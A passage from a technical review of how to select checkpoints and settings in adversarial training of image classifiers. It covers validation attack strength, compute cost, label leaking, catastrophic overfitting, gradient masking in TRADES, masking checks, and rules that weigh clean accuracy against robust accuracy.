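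The validation attack must use the same perturbation budget for every candidate, even when the search includes several values of ε for training. Otherwise, each network would be tested only against the attack used to train it, and the one trained with the smallest budget would have the easiest test. In Hou and Liu's experiment, the ResNet-18 trained at 1/255 would then score more than 40 points higher than the one trained at 8/255. The validation budget should be the one the final model is meant to withstand.

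The random starting points add a little noise. To follow individual images through a training run, Pan fixed the random seed so that PGD-10 began from the same starting points at every checkpoint. This is a sensible default for comparing checkpoints because it removes one source of random variation. The final perturbations still differ because each checkpoint has its own gradients.

### Why stored examples measure something else

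An adversarial example exploits the weaknesses of the model whose gradients produced it, and a different model may not share them. Attacking the validation images once and reusing the altered images for every checkpoint may therefore miss weaknesses in the other checkpoints, though it would take less compute because each later evaluation would need only one run of the network per image.

Goodfellow and colleagues measured how much this matters with two networks, one trained normally and one trained on FGSM examples:

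| Source of the FGSM examples | Error of the ordinary network | Error of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| The adversarially trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

Testing both networks on stored examples made against the adversarially trained network would have shrunk the gap between them from 71.5 points to 23.0. The ordinary network would have appeared to have 59.1% robust accuracy, although its accuracy on examples made against it was only 10.6%. Stored examples can also be slightly harder than fresh ones. The adversarially trained network made more errors on examples made against the ordinary network than on those made against itself, which suggests that FGSM was not finding the worst perturbations against it.

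With stored adversarial validation examples, a network could appear to become more robust over the epochs just because its weights had moved away from the ones used to create the examples. Adversarial training attacks its images again each time it uses them for the same reason.

The error would probably be smaller between two robust networks. Wang and colleagues attacked networks from four adversarial training methods with PGD-10 and found that, for more than 80% of test images, either all four networks withstood the attack or all four failed. Examples made against one network that succeeded in fooling it usually fooled the other three too. So stored examples might well separate a robust network from an undefended one. But choosing a checkpoint often means comparing networks that differ by a point or less, and the result depends on the minority of images on which they disagree.

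### How strong the attack should be

Recent papers use PGD for this step but differ in the number of iterations:

| Work | Training attack | Attack used to choose the checkpoint | Attacks in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Yao, 2026 | Mostly single-step, depending on the method | PGD-10 | PGD-10, PGD-20, PGD-50, AutoAttack, CR Attack |
| Wang and Liu, 2025 | PGD-10, except for TRADES | PGD-20 | PGD-20, AutoAttack |
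| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | PGD-10 | PGD-10 | PGD-10, PGD-100, AutoAttack |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | PGD-10 | PGD-40 | AutoAttack's two PGD versions, MultiTargeted |

Wang and Liu say they use PGD-20 to keep AutoAttack out of training, the same reason Wang and colleagues give for PGD-10. So a validation attack can do this without being identical to the training attack. Gowal and colleagues separated the stages the most, with a final test that could take at least 3,000 gradient steps on a single image.

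Running PGD for more than ten steps seems to change little. Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results include 13 methods with at least 47% accuracy under AutoAttack. Going from PGD-10 to PGD-50 lowered the measured accuracy of these methods by 0.5 to 1.1 points and reversed the order of only 2 of the 78 pairs. The methods in each of those two pairs were within 0.1 points of each other under both attacks. AutoAttack ordered 17 pairs differently from PGD-10. These results suggest that using a different kind of attack matters more than using a longer one, though they compare training methods, and checkpoints from a single run may behave differently.

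Croce and Hein offer an explanation. In their experiments, the loss under PGD with a fixed step size levelled off after a few iterations. Extremely small steps avoided this plateau but did not give better results. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading guide to an attack's strength. Their version of PGD starts with large steps and halves the step size when progress slows, so it makes better use of extra iterations.

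Using fewer than ten steps is riskier. FGSM is a poor validation attack for networks trained with it, because they can learn to resist that one step and nothing else. In one of Pan's FGSM runs, PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch, while the network kept resisting FGSM. Even a three-step attack missed the collapse, with accuracy against it rising to 86%. Single-step training therefore needs a longer validation attack, such as PGD-10. For PGD-10 training, the training attack is a reasonable default, and using PGD-20 or PGD-40 is a precaution that takes little extra compute.

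### What it costs

The cost is easiest to count in gradient passes. One gradient pass means running one image forward through the network and then computing gradients backward. Each PGD step needs one pass per image, and so does the weight update that follows the attack. Pan divided the CIFAR-10 training data into 49,000 images for training and 1,000 for validation. With that split, an epoch of PGD-10 training takes 49,000 × 11 = 539,000 passes, and an epoch of single-step training takes 49,000 × 2 = 98,000. Validation with PGD-10 takes 1,000 × 10 = 10,000. The added cost is therefore:

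$$\frac{10{,}000}{539{,}000}\approx 1.9\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10{,}000}{98{,}000}\approx 10.2\%$$

This leaves out the forward runs that produce the clean and final predictions, which add less than one gradient pass per image.

AutoAttack takes far more computation. Its first attack makes 100 steps, and the second attack and FAB each make 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels, for a total of at least 1,900 gradient passes per image. Square Attack can then add 5,000 queries, each of which is a forward pass. AutoAttack stops working on an image once one attack succeeds, so only images that withstand every attack need the full amount. If 500 of the 1,000 validation images survive, those alone require at least 950,000 gradient passes, plus 2.5 million forward passes.

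| Attack on 1,000 validation images | Gradient passes | Relative to an epoch of PGD-10 training | Relative to an epoch of single-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 10,000 | 2% | 10% |
| PGD-20 | 20,000 | 4% | 20% |
| PGD-40 | 40,000 | 7% | 41% |
| AutoAttack, 500 images surviving | At least 950,000 | At least 176% | At least 969% |

Running times differ from these ratios because loading and preparing images also takes time. By the pass count, PGD-10 training should take 5.5 times as long as FGSM training, but in Pan and Yao's benchmark PGD training took only 3.5 times as long (about 70 seconds per epoch, compared with 20 for FGSM). If their PGD training used ten steps and the nine extra passes per image account for the whole difference, 10,000 passes would take about 1.1 seconds. PGD-10 validation would then add around 2% to an epoch of PGD training and 6% to an epoch of FGSM training,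 so the 10% estimate may be somewhat high.

Running AutoAttack after every epoch would nearly triple the computation needed for PGD-10 training and increase that of single-step training more than tenfold, even without counting Square Attack. Single-step methods exist to save computing time, so such an increase would defeat their purpose. Researchers sometimes cut AutoAttack down even for final tests, which happen once per model. *Stop Walking in Circles!*, a study of how to end PGD attacks sooner, notes that evaluations often run for 1,000 or more iterations and calls this "an exorbitant cost". *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested on only a quarter of the CIFAR test images and reduced the steps from 100 to 40 because computing resources were limited. It also left out FAB, which had posed little threat to the models in the study.

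A compromise that takes less compute is to choose a few finalists with PGD-10 and then run only AutoAttack's two PGD versions on them. On Pan's models, adding FAB and Square Attack changed the measured accuracy by at most 0.02 points. With 500 surviving images, this shorter test takes about 500,000 gradient passes per finalist, a little less than one epoch of PGD-10 training. But if AutoAttack is also the final test, most of it will already have been used in the selection.

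## When the validation attack overstates robustness

No practical attack finds every perturbation that would fool a model, so measured robust accuracy is usually too high, by an amount that differs between models. For candidate i,

$$V_i = R_i + O_i$$

where V is the robust accuracy measured on the validation images, R is the worst-case accuracy on the same images, and O is the overstatement: the share of images that survive the attack although some other allowed perturbation would succeed. If O were the same for every candidate, ranking by V would still put them in the right order. Gradient masking makes it much larger for some models than for others, and the candidate with the highest V may then be the one that best defeats the validation attack.

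Training more models makes it more likely that the selected one has masked gradients. Suppose that one training run in ten ends with masked gradients, and that masked runs always score higher than the rest. The chance of selecting a masked model is 10% with a single run, but 1 − 0.9³⁶, or about 98%, when selecting the highest-scoring of 36 runs. Real rates vary a great deal with the training settings, and not every masked run scores highest, but training more models still increases the risk.

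### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found an early example on ImageNet. They trained one copy of Inception v3, a large convolutional network, partly on FGSM examples. For another copy they used a different single-step attack, which moves the image towards the class that the network considers least likely. They then tested each network with its own training attack, at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255:

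| Attack in training and testing | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM-trained network was about 12 points more accurate on images attacked at 8/255 than on clean ones, because it could infer the true label from the perturbation. A single full-sized step adds a simple, predictable pattern that a network can learn to recognise during training. Kurakin and colleagues call a label leaked when the network correctly classifies an example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one made without it. The effect vanished with attacks that don't use the true label. It also vanished with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

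Label leaking can determine which training method ranks first. When Kurakin and colleagues tested several networks with FGSM at 8/255, the network trained on FGSM examples had 85.3% accuracy, while the two trained on steps towards a random class or the least likely class had 76.5% and 76.2%. The FGSM-trained network would therefore rank above these two by almost nine points, although its clean accuracy of 74.9% was the lowest of all the networks in the comparison.

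The other networks were not very robust either. One trained on steps towards the least likely class had 23.5% accuracy under a multi-step attack at 8/255, slightly below the 26.4% of an undefended network.

The ordinary validation procedure counts an image as robust only if the network also labels its clean version correctly. This rule would cap the FGSM-trained network's score at 76.6%, but leaked labels would still inflate the score below that cap. Leaking can also be too small to push robust accuracy above clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST network from the paper that introduced FGSM and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the network still made more errors on attacked digits than on clean ones. So although robust accuracy above clean accuracy is a sure sign of a faulty measurement, the measurement can also be faulty when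 robust accuracy is lower.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Choosing checkpoints by PGD accuracy avoids label leaking, but single-step training can still fail abruptly. In *Fast is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with several versions of FGSM and tested it with a strong PGD attack (50 steps, ten random restarts). Some versions worked well, but in others PGD accuracy fell to zero within a couple of epochs while the network remained robust to FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

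| Version of FGSM in training | Clean, full run | PGD, full run | Clean, stopped early | PGD, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | – | – |

Their check for the collapse runs PGD-5 once on a single batch of 128 training images at the end of each epoch, and stops training if accuracy on them suddenly drops. Training images are sufficient because the collapse affects them too. The check needs only 640 gradient passes, against 100,000 for an epoch of single-step training on all 50,000 images. With so few images, an accuracy near 45% has a standard error of more than 4 points, so the check can detect a fall to zero but cannot rank checkpoints. Someone who already measures PGD-10 accuracy on validation images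 after every epoch doesn't need it. Stopping early recovers only part of what was lost, as both networks stopped this way were well behind the version that never collapsed.

Pan counts a run as collapsed when PGD-10 validation accuracy falls by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM validation accuracy remains above 30%. Anyone can apply this definition to an ordinary training log, but its thresholds suit CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, no method in Pan and Yao's benchmark reached even 27% under PGD-10, so a fall to zero would be less than the required 30 points.

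Pan also saved checkpoints every 100 batches during the collapse of an FGSM-trained network. Between two consecutive checkpoints, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A weighted average of the two would have risen if clean accuracy had more than about 83% of the weight.

### What causes the collapse, and how often it happens

Wong and colleagues suspected that the training examples lacked variety. When FGSM starts from the clean image, it moves each pixel value by exactly −ε, 0 or +ε, so the network never trains on perturbations between those values. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, many of the successful perturbations were in between.

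*SORA* develops this idea under the name epsilon overfitting. A collapsed network trained at 8/255 had high accuracy under FGSM at 6/255 but very low accuracy at 2/255. The network had enlarged the correctly labelled region around the point where FGSM lands but left a misclassified region between the clean input and that point. This would also explain how accuracy on FGSM examples can rise above clean accuracy without the network inferring the label from the perturbation, so label leaking may not be the only cause.

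Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, point to the shape of the gradient instead. They estimate how many of an image's d pixel values matter to the gradient g with a participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos\angle\big(g,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)=\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d}$$

The ratio is d when all pixel values have gradients of equal size and 1 when only one has a nonzero gradient. FGSM moves every value by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. If the ratio is 300 on a CIFAR-10 image, where d is 3,072, the cosine between the gradient and the FGSM step is only about 0.31. Mehouachi and Jabari argue that collapse occurs when gradients are this concentrated and the attack still uses the full per-pixel budget.

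In their experiments, training collapsed with a per-pixel limit of 8/255 but not with a limit of 32/255 on the perturbation's total (Euclidean) length. However, a perturbation that uses the full per-pixel limit has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, roughly 14 times the other limit, so the smaller perturbations alone might explain the stability.

Pan asks why training doesn't undo the damage. Moving in a straight line from averaged weights that were still robust to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the PGD-10 accuracy. The training loss therefore barely pushes the weights back towards robustness. This is compatible with the other explanations, which concern how the attack becomes ineffective.

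How often training collapses depends on the method and the starting point. Pan's single-step method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without intervention. Pan also found 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in the training curves from Pan and Yao's benchmark. In 7 of them, the running average of the weights never collapsed, which is a good reason to evaluate and keep the averaged weights. Even small code changes can affect which runs collapse. Adding measurements during training altered the sequence of random numbers, which changed which of Pan's seeds collapsed.

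Collapse seems to be much rarer when training starts from a network that is already robust. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned a robust image transformer on the Caltech256 image dataset. With FGSM at 4/255 and 8/255, they saw no catastrophic overfitting, and peak PGD-10 accuracy was within a point of that from PGD-7 training. When they updated all the weights, overfitting began at 12/255, and FGSM was 10 points behind at 16/255. The network stayed stable up to 32/255 when they trained only the final layer. They suggest that changing fewer weights makes collapse less likely.

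### Two TRADES runs that differ only in their random seed

A PGD-10 check catches most of these collapses because PGD-10 accuracy itself falls. It offers no protection when masked gradients defeat PGD-10 as well. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, and kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 validation accuracy. Two runs with these settings and different seeds gave the following results:

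| Measurement | Regular run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD-10 | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| AutoAttack's PGD with cross-entropy loss | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| AutoAttack's PGD with its other loss | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| Full AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The masked run is ahead on both accuracies that a normal selection would use. With weight w on clean accuracy, its lead in the combined score is

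$$2.30\,w + 4.31\,(1-w)$$

which is positive for every w from 0 to 1, so no choice of weight can prevent the mistake. With AutoAttack in place of PGD-10, the difference becomes 2.30w − 9.85(1 − w), and the regular run wins unless w is above 0.81.

Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, left the most images correctly classified of AutoAttack's four attacks on the regular run, but by far the fewest on the masked run. When random search beats attacks that can follow the gradient, the gradient is probably misleading.

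Li and colleagues then trained ten networks at each of several settings. They counted a run as masked if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least 8 points higher than its accuracy under Square Attack. The table gives the number of masked runs out of ten:

| β | Batch 512, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
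| 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A small β, small batches and a high learning rate make masking more common. Even β = 6, one of the original TRADES values, produced a masked run with the common defaults of 128 for batch size and 0.1 for learning rate. With ten runs per setting, a setting with no masked runs could still have a true masking rate of about one in four. Masking also seems more common on datasets with more classes. At β = 1 and a batch size of 256, one of six CIFAR-10 runs was masked, compared with all ten on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, two of three runs were masked, and at β = 3 all three were.

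Li and colleagues kept the learning rate constant in those runs, which is unusual in practice. When they lowered it twice during training, as many researchers do, the runs with β = 3 and β = 6 were all regular but those with β = 1 were still all masked. These are averages over three runs per setting on CIFAR-100, with the combined scores at w = 0.5 added:

| β | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Score with PGD-10 | Score with AutoAttack |
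|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.73% | 28.80% | 4.82% | 45.77 | 33.78 |
| 3 | 58.60% | 28.49% | 22.86% | 43.55 | 40.73 |
| 6 | 55.72% | 29.40% | 24.40% | 42.56 | 40.06 |

Ranking by PGD-10 accuracy alone would narrowly select β = 6, the most robust setting. Once clean accuracy has more than about 8% of the weight, the combined score selects β = 1 instead, and that model has less than 5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy normally favours a small β, and here PGD-10 accuracy barely offsets that.

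This seems to happen because the TRADES attack is designed to increase the same difference in predictions that training reduces. A network can keep that difference small either by making its predictions stable or by making its gradients useless to the attack. In the affected runs, accuracy was sometimes higher on attacked training images than on clean ones, as in label leaking, although this attack never uses the label. When Li and colleagues replaced the TRADES attack with ordinary PGD, the overstatement disappeared, but clean accuracy fell to 50.26%. Adversarial weight perturbation, a technique meant to smooth the loss, made gradient masking more common. At β = 3, it raised the number of masked runs from seven to all ten.

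Some masked runs recovered by themselves later in training, so a single run can contain both masked and regular checkpoints. Choosing between them by PGD-10 accuracy may favour the masked ones.

### Smaller and less regular overstatements

A model that masks gradients can still be fairly robust. Gowal and colleagues found that MART tends to mask gradients moderately. In an extreme case, a large MART-trained network had 71.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 but 60.63% under their stronger attacks. A ten-point overstatement is still dangerous, because it is several times larger than the differences that usually separate good candidates.

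Gowal and colleagues also compared six combinations of training loss and inner maximiser. One was PGD training with an attack on the margin, the difference between the network's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. They tested all six with PGD-40, using the same margin loss, and with their stronger attacks. The margin-trained network ranked first under PGD-40, at 54.72%, but second to last under the stronger attacks, at 48.79%. The most robust network under the stronger attacks, a form of TRADES, scored 52.76% on them and 54.19% under PGD-40. Its clean accuracy was also lower than the margin-trained network's (83.01% against 85.12%), so any weighting of clean and PGD-40 accuracy would rank it below that network. The extra steps of PGD-40 did not correct the ranking, probably because the validation attack used the same loss as the training attack. Gowal and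 colleagues conclude that validation, too, needs attacks stronger than PGD-20.

In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, the normal overstatement was between 4.0 and 7.1 points, measured as accuracy under PGD-10 minus accuracy under AutoAttack. Of the 21 methods, 19 fell in this range. The exceptions were SSAT, with a gap of 14.1 points, and ELLE, with 18.3. SSAT scored 4 points higher than plain PGD training under PGD-10 but 6 points lower under AutoAttack.

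ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss to prevent catastrophic overfitting, averaged 32.46% AutoAttack accuracy over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce these figures. Under PGD-10, it averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of only 3.46 points, so no run can have scored below about 46.7%. Someone checking only PGD-10 accuracy would not have noticed any failure.

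### Checks for masking and what they miss

The most direct check is to run a gradient-free attack on some of the validation images. Square Attack on 200 images is enough to detect a case like Li and colleagues' masked run. The gap between PGD-10 and Square Attack was 16.6 points on that run, or about 33 images out of 200, and practically zero on the regular run. If the two attacks disagree on a tenth of the images, the gap has a standard error of about 2 points. The check needs at most a million forward passes (5,000 for each image that stays correctly classified), so it makes more sense to do it once per run, on the best checkpoint, than after every epoch.

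Li and colleagues' threshold of 8 points can serve as a warning, but it would miss a run with a gap of 7 points. Square Attack is also often weaker than PGD on models without masking, which can hide a moderate overstatement. The threshold doesn't apply to the gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack, because AutoAttack's stronger gradient-based attacks lower the accuracy of healthy models too. In Pan and Yao's results, a limit of 8 points on that gap would flag only unstable methods on the two CIFAR datasets: SSAT and ELLE on CIFAR-10, and NuAT on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, it would flag two methods whose gaps, 8.2 and 8.4 points, are barely larger than the next method's 7.9.

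Pan also uses an 8-point threshold for a different comparison. When PGD-10 validation accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value so far in the run, the program resets the weights to their running average. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, the largest such fall was 6.5 points, while each collapse began with a fall of at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of 8 points triggered the reset in time, and the final model had 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch too late and the model ended at 7.94%. The rule can trigger only if PGD-10 accuracy falls, so it would miss the masked TRADES runs.

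Another approach is to test whether the attack has finished its job. Li and colleagues use the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For a clean image x and the image xᵏ that PGD reaches after k steps, it is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\;\nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle=\varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x L(x^k)\big\|_1-\big\langle x^k-x,\;\nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle$$

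This measure estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it changed linearly from the point where the attack stopped, summing a contribution from each pixel value. Suppose the budget is 8 levels and raising one value by a level would increase the loss by 0.01. That value contributes nothing if the attack has already raised it by 8 levels, 0.05 if the attack has raised it by only 3, and 0.16 if the attack has lowered it by 8. A high total means that PGD stopped far from where its gradient points, as happens on a rugged loss surface.

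In one masked run, FOSC jumped at epoch 102 while PGD-10 accuracy barely moved. Li and colleagues therefore save a checkpoint only if its FOSC is below a threshold. When FOSC exceeds the threshold, they also add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch to push the network out of the masked state. With the same seeds, this raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.92% to 19.99% but lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 27.63% to 24.50%, so anyone judging the repair by PGD-10 would have rejected it.

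FOSC can miss a failed attack, because it is also zero when an overconfident network's gradients vanish and PGD cannot move. The threshold also depends on the scale of the loss, so it needs to be calibrated on runs that a stronger attack has shown to be sound.

Comparing gradient directions avoids the problem of scale. One of Pan's collapsed checkpoints had 43.2% PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images but 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between its training-attack direction and a PGD direction was only 0.055, compared with about 0.8 before the collapse. Multiplying the selection score by this cosine would have ruled out the checkpoint. *SORA* proposes a similar cosine between two gradients that single-step training already computes, one before and one after the attack step. In a CIFAR-10 run, that cosine began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. The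 gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is a less reliable warning, because Pan saw 15-point gaps in healthy runs.

Training several seeds per setting shows whether a result is stable, as long as one looks at the spread instead of just keeping the best run. Gowal and colleagues trained two models per setting and kept the one with the higher robust validation accuracy. If one run in ten is masked and masked runs score higher, this raises the chance of selecting a masked run from 10% to 19%. A few seeds are also weak evidence that a setting is stable. Pan points out that four runs without a collapse are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collapse rate as high as 53%, and that ruling out a rate above 10% would take 29 runs. When every run at a setting is masked, as with TRADES at β = 1, the seeds agree with each other but all overstate robustness.

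A stronger attack on a few finalists corrects the ranking if at least one of them is a sound model. AutoAttack's two PGD versions would have ranked Li and colleagues' regular run first, because together they would have left at most 18.85% of images correctly classified on the masked run and at least 20.27% on the regular one. They would still have overstated the masked run's accuracy by up to 8 points, so Square Attack is worth adding. But if the search covers β = 1, 3 and 6 and the finalists are the three runs with the highest combined scores, all three may well be masked runs with β = 1. Taking the best run from each value of β, or running Square Attack before choosing the finalists, makes this less likely.

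One of Pan's collapsed runs would probably have passed most of these checks. Until the end of training, it kept 59.2% PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images and a healthy gradient cosine of 0.854, but on the test images its accuracy was 25.6% under PGD-50 and about 7.5% under AutoAttack. Pan believes that the network had memorised the validation distribution and that no statistic computed on validation images can detect this. But the comparison changes the attack as well as the images, so a network that withstands ten PGD steps but not fifty could produce similar numbers. The healthy cosine is evidence against this second explanation. Running the same strong attack on both sets of images would help distinguish the two.

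## Combining clean and adversarial accuracy in one rule

After a strong attack has confirmed the robust accuracies, each candidate has a clean accuracy C and a robust accuracy R, and the candidate with the higher C often has the lower R. Choosing a single model therefore requires a rule for comparing these pairs. Researchers use four such rules, though more often to describe finished models than to choose among candidates.

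### Four rules

The simplest rule is a weighted mean:

$$S_\lambda = \lambda C + (1-\lambda)R, \qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

The weight λ on clean accuracy is the same as w in the combined score. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Wang and Wei, 2023) sets it to 0.5. The paper trains small networks to imitate two larger ones, one accurate on clean images and one robust. For every method it compares, it keeps the checkpoint with the highest equally weighted mean of clean and adversarial accuracy. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) also averages clean and AutoAttack accuracy with equal weights, but only to report results.

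The harmonic mean is low whenever either accuracy is low:

$$H = \frac{2CR}{C+R}$$

The harmonic mean of clean and adversarial accuracy has at least two names in this field. *On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as the Harmonic Robustness Score and reported it for networks without any adversarial training. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (Gowda, Zonooz and Arani, 2024) used it to compare training methods and called it the Natural-Robustness Ratio, although it is not a ratio of the two accuracies. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports both the equal mean and the harmonic mean, but only after choosing each run's checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy alone. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*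 (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) compared two regularisation settings by the harmonic mean and then used the better one for each method in a later experiment.

A third rule sets a limit on how much clean accuracy the defence may cost. If C₀ is the clean accuracy of a reference model and b is the largest acceptable loss, one keeps the most robust candidate within the limit:

$$\max_i\; R_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad C_0 - C_i \le b$$

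Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, select checkpoints in this way.

The fourth rule only eliminates candidates. It discards a model if some other model is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one of them. The models that remain form the Pareto frontier:

$$P=\{\,i:\ \text{no } j \text{ has } C_j\ge C_i,\ R_j\ge R_i \text{ and at least one strict inequality}\,\}$$

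Papers on adversarial training often plot such frontiers, but not always for clean and adversarial accuracy. Pan and Yao plot training time against AutoAttack accuracy, and Sournac and colleagues plot the equally weighted mean of clean and adversarial accuracy against a measure of how well a model's uncertainty indicates its errors.

| Work | Rule | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | Equal mean | Selects checkpoints and reports results |
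| Sournac and colleagues, 2026 | Equal mean | Reports only |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Equal mean and harmonic mean | Reports only |
| Devaguptapu and colleagues, 2020 | Harmonic mean | Reports only |
| Gowda and colleagues, 2024 | Harmonic mean and plain sum | Reports only |
| Takahashi and colleagues, 2026 | Harmonic mean | Reports results and selects a regularisation setting |
| Kira and colleagues, 2026 | Clean-accuracy budget | Selects checkpoints and settings |

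If one model is better than another on both accuracies, it also has a higher weighted mean and a higher harmonic mean, and it satisfies any budget that the worse model satisfies. Except when there are exact ties or a weight is 0 or 1, the first three rules therefore select a model on the frontier, though they may select different ones.

### What the weight means

Suppose an attacker alters a share a of all inputs, picked at random, and leaves the others alone. The model labels a share C of the unaltered inputs correctly and a share R of the altered ones, so its overall accuracy is

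$$(1-a)\,C + a\,R$$

This is the weighted mean with λ = 1 − a. Zhao and colleagues define their score in much the same way, as accuracy on inputs drawn from either a clean or an adversarial distribution. Their λ of 0.5 corresponds to attacking half of the inputs.

The score can also be written as R + λ(C − R), so an image counts as 1 if it is classified correctly under attack, λ if it is classified correctly only without the attack, and 0 if it is misclassified even without it.

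An attack on half of all inputs would be very unusual for most classifiers, but a large weight on robust accuracy can still make sense if errors under attack do more damage. Let such an error cost k times as much as an ordinary one. The expected cost per input is then (1 − a)(1 − C) + ka(1 − R), and the model with the lowest cost is the one with the highest weighted mean at

$$\lambda = \frac{1-a}{(1-a)+ka}$$

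If an attacker alters 1% of inputs and all errors are equally harmful, λ, the weight on clean accuracy, is 0.99. It falls to about 0.91 if errors under attack are 10 times as harmful, and to 0.5 if they are 99 times as harmful. Equal weights are therefore a strong assumption about how often attacks occur, how much harm they do, or both, although papers usually present them as neutral.

This interpretation holds only if attackers behave the same way whichever model is in use. Real attackers may well try more often once they find that their attacks succeed, which would make a weak model worse than its score indicates. If R is overstated, the score is too.

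Comparing two models does not require an exact λ, only knowing on which side of their tie it lies. Let model 1 have the higher clean accuracy and model 2 the higher robust accuracy. Setting λC₁ + (1 − λ)R₁ equal to λC₂ + (1 − λ)R₂ and collecting terms gives

$$\lambda\,(C_1-C_2) = (1-\lambda)(R_2-R_1) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda^{*}=\frac{R_2-R_1}{(C_1-C_2)+(R_2-R_1)}$$

Model 1 scores higher when λ is above λ*, and model 2 scores higher when it is below. If model 1 leads by 1 point on clean images and trails by 3 points under attack, their scores are equal at λ* = 3/4, so model 1 is the better choice only if fewer than a quarter of inputs are attacked.

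### Three models and four answers

Three results from Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 benchmark show how much the rule matters. They are test accuracies averaged over three seeds, used here only to illustrate the arithmetic. A real selection would use validation accuracies.

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Equal mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | **85.35%** | 44.33% | 64.84 | 58.35 |
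| GAT | 85.10% | 49.15% | **67.13** | 62.31 |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 82.36% | **50.49%** | 66.43 | **62.60** |

Plain PGD training has the highest clean accuracy, GAT has the highest equal mean, and PGD training with weight averaging has the highest harmonic mean and the highest robust accuracy. These three models form the benchmark's Pareto frontier on CIFAR-10, since each of the other 18 methods has lower clean accuracy and lower AutoAttack accuracy than at least one of them.

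GAT is 2.74 points better than the weight-averaged model on clean images and 1.34 points worse under attack. They tie at

$$\lambda^{*}=\frac{1.34}{2.74+1.34}\approx 0.33$$

Plain PGD training and GAT tie at λ = 4.82/(0.25 + 4.82), or about 0.95. The weight-averaged model is therefore best for λ below 0.33, GAT between 0.33 and 0.95, and plain PGD training above 0.95. This means plain PGD training is best only if an attacker alters fewer than 5% of inputs, and the weight-averaged model is best only if an attacker alters more than about two thirds.

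GAT scores best over a wide enough range of λ that choosing it doesn't require a precise value, but the boundaries of that range are uncertain. If the clean and adversarial accuracy gaps between GAT and the weight-averaged model each change by one standard deviation across seeds, in opposite directions, the λ at which the two models tie moves to anywhere between about 0.27 and 0.39.

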